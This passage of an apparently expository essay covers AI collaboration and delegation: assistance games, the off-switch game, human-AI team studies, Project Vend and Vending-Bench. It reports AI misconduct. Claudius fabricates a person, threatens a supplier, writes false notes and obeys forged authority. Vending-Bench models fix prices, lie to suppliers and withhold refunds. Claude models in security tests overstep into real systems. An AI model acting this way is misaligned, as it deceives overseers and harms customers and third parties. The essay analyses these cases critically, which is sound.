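Wu and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the original model and with a version instructed to ask questions.

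| Model | Document's similarity to the target (out of 100) | Code that passed | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative to the better of the two other models, and is two to four points in absolute terms. All three versions failed most of the code and maths problems. CollabLLM's conversations were also shorter.

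On a different set of questions, some of them ambiguous, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The training made the model somewhat better at telling when to ask, but also more inclined to ask in general, as one might expect if *J* rewards questions for their own sake.

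In the study with people, 201 online workers each wrote a document, such as a blog post, with one of the three models. Of those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document as very good, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users also finished 10.4% faster than people with the original model and 15.6% faster than people with the model that had been told to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Some complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. The study relied on the writers' ratings of their own documents. It also required everyone to exchange at least eight turns with the model, so it can't show whether people with a simple request would have preferred a draft straight away.

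Later work tries to fix problems with the simulated user and the reward. According to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), language models that are only instructed to play a user lack realism and drift away from how real users behave. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) therefore trains the simulator first, then trains the assistant in live conversation with it. The reward in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) is task performance minus a penalty for the number of turns and the length of messages, so a needless question lowers the assistant's reward.

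*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) offers newer evidence from people. Its trained assistant produced results closer to the target and asked fewer yes-or-no questions. It also used about 1,420 fewer tokens per round because it did much less internal reasoning, although it wrote slightly more to the user.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

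The formal idea behind this kind of training is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). Here *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the person's and the machine's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible θ, so it has to treat the person's actions as evidence of what they want.

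In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.53, she slightly prefers paperclips. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. But a robot that saw this would conclude that she prefers paperclips, without knowing how slightly, and make 90 of them, worth 47.7. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.06, but the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

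She therefore benefits from teaching the robot, even if her own work suffers slightly, and the robot benefits from learning. Neither teaching nor learning needs a separate reward. A model that imitates or predicts what people do when they work alone would miss such teaching signals.

### When to ask, act or wait

The model should ask a question if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the user's effort. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that the goods on the $800 invoice in the analyst's ledgers arrived by March 31. If a right correction is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7. Asking is worth 1 − *c*, where *c* is the effort of the analyst's call to the warehouse, measured on the same scale, so the model should ask if *c* is below 0.3.

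If she would notice a wrong correction, and fixing it would subtract *k* from the value of the result, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3(1 − *k*). When *c* and *k* are both 0.1, acting is worth 0.97 and asking is worth 0.90, so the model should act and let her fix any mistake. But if she notices only half of the wrong corrections, the value of acting drops to 0.835 and asking is better again. How often a collaborator should ask therefore depends partly on how well the person checks its work.

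*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that makes this comparison before each turn. It lists what the user might mean, estimates how much each answer would help, and asks only if asking seems better than not asking. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied about half of the preferences. An assistant that always asked did equally well but needed eleven times as many questions. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask. REVOIR needs no extra training, but its developers have so far tested it only with simulated users.

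When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and other reasoning models more time to think, the models tended to ask fewer questions. They seemed to put the extra effort into writing a better answer based on whatever they had assumed.

The same calculation applies to asking permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a machine that can act, do nothing, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting without waiting has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. If the machine waits and she always decides correctly, she stops the harmful action and the expected value rises to 8. A machine that is unsure what she wants therefore has a reason to leave her in control, even without a separate rule requiring it.

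The reason to wait weakens if she makes mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, which beats acting only if *e* is below 43%. If the machine is 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if she is wrong less than about 6% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

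### What the game assumes about people

An assistance game assumes that the person knows what she wants. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some human values can't be ranked on a single scale, the goal the machine is trying to estimate doesn't exist. The game can represent uncertainty about which goal she has, but not about whether she has one. This limitation matters little for reconciling ledgers, because people and auditors agree on what a correct reconciliation is. It matters more for a wedding speech or a business plan, which people often work out by reacting to drafts. CollabLLM's simulated user, by contrast, has the finished article from the start.

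Goals can also change during the work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change between rounds, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. This excludes cases where a draft changes what the writer wants. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist without that restriction.

The machine also has to interpret people correctly. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Her only sensible move for the shape she wants is to put a block at the side, but a block at the side or on top would suit the other shape. If the robot assumes that she acts as though she were alone, a side block doubles the odds it gives to her shape. If it initially gave the other shape a probability above two-thirds, it will still build the wrong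 one, and none of her moves can stop it. A robot that treats her moves as deliberate signals avoids this, because someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top.

### Training on an assistance game

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on an assistance game set in Minecraft, a computer game where players build with blocks. The assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person sees the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block.

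With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could lead it to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. Their method trains the assistant to predict the house and the person's next moves, and then to plan from those predictions.

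In simulation, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and saved the simulated person about 65 of 245 actions. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

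The choice of simulated person mattered here too. Simulated players that only maximized the reward finished about 80% of the house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The most useful simulated players combined planning with imitation of recorded human play.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as the moves. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the user can't see. The assistant would then be rewarded for fixing a bug even if the user would never have noticed it, whereas training on approval would not reward that fix.

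### Whether pairs beat the better partner

Sharing a task makes most sense if the pair does better than either partner could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

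Human-AI pairs scored 0.46 higher than the better partner when that was the person, and 0.54 lower when it was the AI. They also did worse than the better partner on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but this was the only one of the four differences that could be due to chance.

In one of the experiments, for example, the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

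Most of that AI was not generative, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only experiments with generative AI. It uses AI agents to find the papers and extract the results, and the October 2026 version includes 420 papers. Pairs again outperformed people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because journals publish slowly, many of the models were probably well behind today's.

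Pairs did better in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, though the comparison isn't randomized. In more than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so a person who judged the advice poorly could lose the benefit of good advice. Dividing the work plausibly makes this less common if each partner does only the part it is better at.

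### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured how AI tools affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time.

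That result applies to early-2025 tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which made it harder to keep people. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR now plans other designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments and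 tasks it sets itself.

Both trials compared developers using AI with developers without it. Neither had the AI do the tasks alone, so they can't show whether the developers still improved on what the AI would have produced.

### How to test a collaborator

A proper test therefore needs to compare the person alone, the model alone, and the two together. It should report results separately for different kinds of case, because a pair that performs worse on average may still perform better on unusual cases.

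Training a model to collaborate should take into account the user's effort, including time spent reading, answering questions and fixing mistakes. The token count in CollabLLM's reward is a rough measure of this effort, but a hundred tokens of legal text take more effort than a hundred tokens of small talk. Another difficulty is that people working side by side don't always take turns. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses Collaborative Gym, a set of tasks such as planning a trip or analysing a table, in which the model and a simulated user can both act in a shared editor or notebook at any time.

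The person is responsible for the result, so she has to understand it and be able to change it. Researchers can test this by changing a requirement halfway through or asking her to repair a fault afterwards, as Sankaranarayanan did with novice programmers. They can also give the model a wrong assumption about what she wants and count the messages she needs to correct it. Lazarski and Fisac's robot would fail that test because no move could correct it.

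Finally, the test should measure whether she relies on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers can do this by including some known errors among the model's answers. Suppose the task has two possible answers and the model is right with probability *p*. She accepts a share *a* of its right answers and overrules a share *r* of its wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*

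This is higher than the model's own accuracy only if *r* ÷ (1 − *a*) is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). In the hotel-review task, where *p* was 0.73, people had to overrule wrong answers more than 2.7 times as readily as right ones to beat the model, and they did not. Asking people how much they trust the model would not reveal this, because higher trust raises *a* and lowers *r*.

### When the model does better alone

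As the model improves, the person has to become a much better judge to be worth consulting. If the model is right 95% of the time, she must be 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, and at 99%, 99 times as likely. Few people could do this just by judging whether an answer looks right, though they might if they knew something the model didn't, such as what the warehouse staff said.

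People may not notice when the model has become better than they are. Singh and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which people who supervise a model's output can fail to learn whether the model's judgment is better than their own. They also cite a trial in which doctors with a language model diagnosed patients no better than doctors without one, although the model did well alone. An operator that wants to know whether the model has become better than the person using it should regularly test the model alone.

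If the model wins, the person should probably stop reviewing every step, but she may still have a part in the task. A model can be good at carrying out a goal without knowing what the goal is. An architect knows more about building houses than his client does, but he still has to ask how she wants to live. The collaborator should then ask the person what she wants and what only she knows, rather than whether its work is correct. There may also be legal or ethical reasons for a person to decide, or the employer may want her to stay in practice in case the model fails. These reasons can justify a somewhat worse result, but the operator should know how much worse.

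Some shared work has already moved toward substitution. Singh and colleagues report that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, and engineers approve it. The model is still a collaborator if the engineer understands the change and sometimes rejects it for good reason, but it has become a substitute if she approves whatever arrives. It can also become a substitute for developers who can't debug the code they approve. In these cases, the operator would do better to treat the work as delegated and pay for proper checks on some of it.

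In the off-switch game, a machine that is nearly certain what a person wants gains little by waiting for her to decide. But the machine estimates its own certainty, and that estimate may be wrong. This is a reason to keep limits on risky actions, like those in OpenAI's Model Spec on what a model may spend or change without asking, even if the model does well on average.

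## Claude as the manager of a small shop

In the overnight reconciliation, a model works with documents. A model running a shop also deals with customers and suppliers, who want things its employer may not want to give. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes what happened when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety.

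The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web and email wholesalers, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for it to read at once. People from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesalers, though Claudius didn't know this.

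Under its instructions, Claudius was the owner of a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The part of the instructions that Anthropic published includes no limit on discounts, but it does allow Claudius to ask Andon Labs questions for free.

### Discounts for everyone

Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused orders for harmful items. But when someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, it bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value.

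Customers also talked Claudius into offering discount codes, and it let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

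Anthropic speculates that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. Nobody tested this against a model without that training, and weak tools and poor memory could explain some of the losses. A shopkeeper that can't easily look up what it paid for an item may accidentally sell it for too little. Anthropic's explanation fits the discounts better than it fits such pricing errors, since Claude kept giving discounts after agreeing they were a mistake, though it may also have forgotten its plan to stop.

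In an ordinary chat, the model is there to help the person typing, but in the shop that person is a customer, whose gain is often the employer's loss. Suppose a customer asks for $5 off a $20 item that cost the shop $17. Agreeing would please the customer but turn the employer's $3 profit into a $2 loss, and the employer isn't in the conversation to object.

### Procedures and an AI boss

The shop did better in its second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, opened branches in New York and London, and had few loss-making weeks by the end. Anthropic had improved its instructions and given it a record of customers and orders, access to what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering, but hadn't trained either model to run a shop. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Because these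 changes overlapped, we can't tell from the sales figures how much each one helped.

Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either to a customer. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic. A rule like this protects the employer's interests when no one else is in the conversation to do so.

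Claudius also got a boss, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. An employer that wants one model to supervise another would probably do better with a differently trained model, or with a fixed rule that blocks any sale below cost.

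### Who could give Claudius orders

Claudius remained poor at judging what it was allowed to do. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. That is below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

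Claudius was also poor at judging who could give it permission. During a vote on a name for the AI boss, an employee said that a whole part of the organization had voted for one option. Claudius believed this without evidence, then mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should be boss, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to retake control.

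Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop in their newsroom. According to the newspaper, one of them produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters got the machine to give away its entire stock.

Under rules like OpenAI's chain of command, a document that a customer uploads carries no authority, whatever it says. An AI shopkeeper needs a practical way to apply that rule, such as confirming any change in who is in charge through a channel that only its employer can write to. Some limits work even if the model believes a forged document. For example, Claudius never had access to a payment system for its own purchases, so a person had to approve every order.

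### Duties to an absent employer and to everyone else

An assistant usually has to satisfy one person, who can correct it. A substitute like Claudius works for an absent employer and deals all day with people it doesn't represent. It owes these people less than it owes its employer, but it still owes customers a true description of the goods and a refund if the product was faulty, though not the lowest possible price. It may bargain hard with suppliers, but it may not invent quotes from their competitors.

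The employer needs a shopkeeper that can refuse a customer politely and keep refusing. It also needs accurate records, since it will learn about most of the work from them. These can fail badly. On March 31, 2025, during the first phase, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff.

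Claudius then described in its notes a meeting with security that never took place. It wrote that security had told it someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how it ended. Claudius had at least tried to contact a person when something seemed wrong, which is what a substitute should do. But an owner who later read the notes to learn what had happened would have found a false explanation and no reason to doubt it.

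A substitute also has to know when to contact someone, because asking about everything defeats the purpose of delegating. A sensible AI shopkeeper would reorder cola without asking, but would ask before hiring a guard, signing an unusual contract or accepting a new boss, because these decisions are rare, hard to undo and outside the job it was given.

### Models told to maximize money

In simulations, Andon Labs has found the opposite failure, in which models make money for the employer at everyone else's expense. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models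 run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended its year with about $8,000. Inc. repeats Andon Labs' list of what it did, which includes price-fixing and lying to suppliers and customers. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. According to *Andon Labs*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic report, the Arena's instructions for a later Claude model threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, so some of the misconduct in that version happened under heavy pressure.

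Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but that testers found none of the earlier deception. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 behaved worse. It lied to a supplier about a competing quote, and in separate business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 followed in July. It invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

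Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three models tested in September. Models often misremember prices, so the testers count a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discounted price it had requested and failed to get. The competitor matched the false price.

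| Model | Average final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
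| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

### Why profit is a poor measure

The models with the highest and lowest balances in the table's middle column both have clean records, and the dishonest ones are in between. A model's balance therefore doesn't show whether it was honest, and honesty doesn't rule out a high score. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and earned less, but much of the difference in earnings came from incompetence. It sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine mostly empty.

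The balance also leaves out other people's losses. An unpaid refund of $3.50 adds $3.50 to the score, and the invented soda price adds 35 cents for every can. Even the employer may not want this money. A price-fixing cartel is illegal, and the lawsuit could arrive well after the year being scored.

A third weakness is that a model can score well by doing very little. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested models on real businesses instead of simulated ones. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 apiece, and ran them without human help for 77 hours from November 30, 2026. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The Claude businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, while the Gemini businesses made one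 sale and lost $256. Three days is too short to judge a model's business sense, but an owner who wanted a working shop would be unlikely to choose a model that lost the least because it did so little.

One defence of the models in the simulation is that they followed instructions that named a single goal, and that no real customer went without a refund. Some of the models reasoned this way too. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 deciding that it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. If the simulation is a game, bluffing may be acceptable, as it is in poker.

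The defence is weaker than it looks, partly because the models kept some rules while breaking others. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" and then pursued it anyway, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the line may depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than on how much harm it would do. When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical options, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Neither pattern proves what a model would do in a real shop. But a substitute works unsupervised, so good conduct that depends on the risk of being caught is of little use to its employer.

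### When the surroundings are real

The defence also assumes that a model can tell a simulation from the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models couldn't do this or didn't try hard enough. During security tests, an outside partner told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A setup mistake had left them connected to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

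The models had good reason to believe the description at first. Anthropic criticised them for continuing to believe it as contrary evidence built up, and for pursuing the task recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as the faults behind this and a related incident.

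It is hard to say how common this is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but a model would have had the opportunity in few of them. The related incident suggests that the rate is much higher when the opportunity exists. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both investigations, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public releases.

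A shopkeeper would make the same kind of mistake by treating a real customer as a test character because an earlier message said the shop was an experiment. If the model is dishonest with real people, somebody loses money, which is much worse than the model losing some points by being honest in a simulation. So a model that is unsure should act as though the people are real. If it finds evidence that its instructions describe the situation wrongly, it should stop and tell someone, because its permission to act was based on that description.

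### Training and testing a substitute

Anthropic suggested in 2025 that developers could train a model to run businesses by rewarding sound decisions and discouraging sales at a loss. That would probably stop the discounts, but if the developer measures soundness by profit alone, the training would also reward the model for leaving the refund unpaid.

A better reward would score how the model treats each party. Some simulated customers should have a valid claim to a refund and others should be bluffing, so a model can't do well by always paying or always refusing. The developer would count the valid claims the model paid and the false ones it turned down, and check the model's statements to suppliers against its records. Profit would still count, but a gate like those EDUARDO uses for tutors should keep a model from raising its score by lying.

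The tasks need to be long, because Claudius's worst failure was offering discounts again days after renouncing them. A test could set a rule in the first week and have a persuasive customer argue against it in the ninth, after the model has condensed its notes several times. It should also include both forged and genuine orders from the employer. If all the orders were forged, a model could pass by ignoring every change of instructions, which would make it useless to a real chief executive.

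Rewards for stopping are the hardest part to get right. Suppose a model earns 1 for finishing a job. With probability *q*, the next step exceeds its authority. If it does, the grader notices with probability *d* and subtracts a penalty, giving −*L* instead of 1. Pressing on is then worth, on average,

1 − *qd*(1 + *L*)

and the model gains by stopping only if a stop earns more than that. Take *L* = 3 and a grader that notices half of all violations. If stopping earns nothing, as in a test scored only on the final result, the model should press on unless it thinks a violation is more likely than not. If a well-founded stop, with a clear report to the employer, earns 0.7, the model should stop once *q* exceeds 15%. But if the grader notices only one violation in ten, the threshold rises to 75%. Rewarding reports therefore doesn't remove the need to catch violations.

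If every stop earned a reward of 0.7, a model would also quit any job it expected to finish less than 70% of the time. Training should therefore include steps that the employer has plainly allowed, where stopping earns nothing. IH-Challenge used the same method to discourage needless refusals.

Real deployments can show what a simulation leaves out, as long as someone reviews what happened. Andon Labs explained in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its network of vending machines was still small enough for staff to check almost every customer interaction by hand. They looked for deception and scams and assessed how well the agents did the job. A firm with thousands of such agents would have to choose which interactions to read. It could start with those that don't show up in its profit figures, such as refused refunds, unusual contracts and any message in which somebody claims to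 be in charge.

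## Epoch AI's test on staff work and the cost of checking

How much of a model's work a firm needs to check depends on how often that work is good enough to use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tried to measure this for its own jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the latest results, from November 2026. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task.

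### Work that a manager would send back

Epoch had run a similar round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. For each task, Epoch listed what it would expect from an employee and scored each model by the share of those expectations its work met. If a model scored 100%, Epoch would be content to leave the task to it. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

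*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected this work or asked for changes if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have satisfied mostly the easier items. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments.

Some of the mistakes were much easier to notice than others. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much, which anyone can see in a few seconds. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To catch that mistake, a reader has to ask why so many runs returned no answer and check the settings.

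In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so an employer who chose between them by that index would have missed the 17-point gap. Other tests of professional work rank them differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. Epoch's tasks are few and come from one research organization, so Fable 5.2's lead may not carry over to other work, such as bookkeeping. A firm that wants to know which model does its work better will probably have to test both on that work, as Epoch did.

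No model passed any task, but that result also depends on which tasks the test includes. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the tasks that remain. Two Claude models also reached the level of an outside contractor, though not of an employee, at analysing a data centre.

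On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when a model has to check its own work.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two larger benchmarks measure how often a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks include writing a price quote for a medical-equipment maker's customer and a report on an insurance claim. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale Labs and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compares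 the two.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 240 real freelance projects |
| Usual output | Text and office documents | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Who grades | Experts, against a professional's version | Experts, against the freelancer's version |
| Top score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

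GDPval's 74% is the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work (60%) or called it a tie (14%). The Remote Labor Index likewise counts a project as automated if the model's version is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The kind of output is a likelier reason than length for the freelance projects being so much harder, since models are generally weaker with images, sound and 3D shapes than with text. In the earlier tests, models also had to use free substitutes for programs such as Photoshop. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so length is probably not the reason.

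Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. In summer 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. (An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).) Some of the rise may come from better test conditions. Each model now gets up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticizes its drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the other models' budget, because its tokens cost more.

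GDPval results are harder to update because OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

Checking is easier in both benchmarks than in an office, because the experts can compare the model's work with a professional's finished version. An employer who delegates a task has no such version, since the reason for delegating is to avoid making one. In both benchmarks, the model also gets everything it needs at the start, and the client never changes the request. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models that score highly to change office jobs more than replace them, with workers spending more time on planning, delegating and checking.

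### What a delegated task costs

Checking can use up the time that a model saves. Measured in minutes of a worker's time, a delegated task costs on average

*m* + *c* + *edr* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L*

Here *m* is the cost of running the model and *c* is the time it takes to check the result. The model makes an error in a share *e* of tasks, and the checker catches a share *d* of those errors. Repairing an error takes *r* minutes, and an uncaught error costs *L*.

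Take an accountant who needs 60 minutes to do a task by hand. With invented figures of *m* = 1, *c* = 15, *e* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8, *r* = 40 and *L* = 300, delegating it costs

1 + 15 + (0.2 × 0.8 × 40) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 300) = 34.4 minutes

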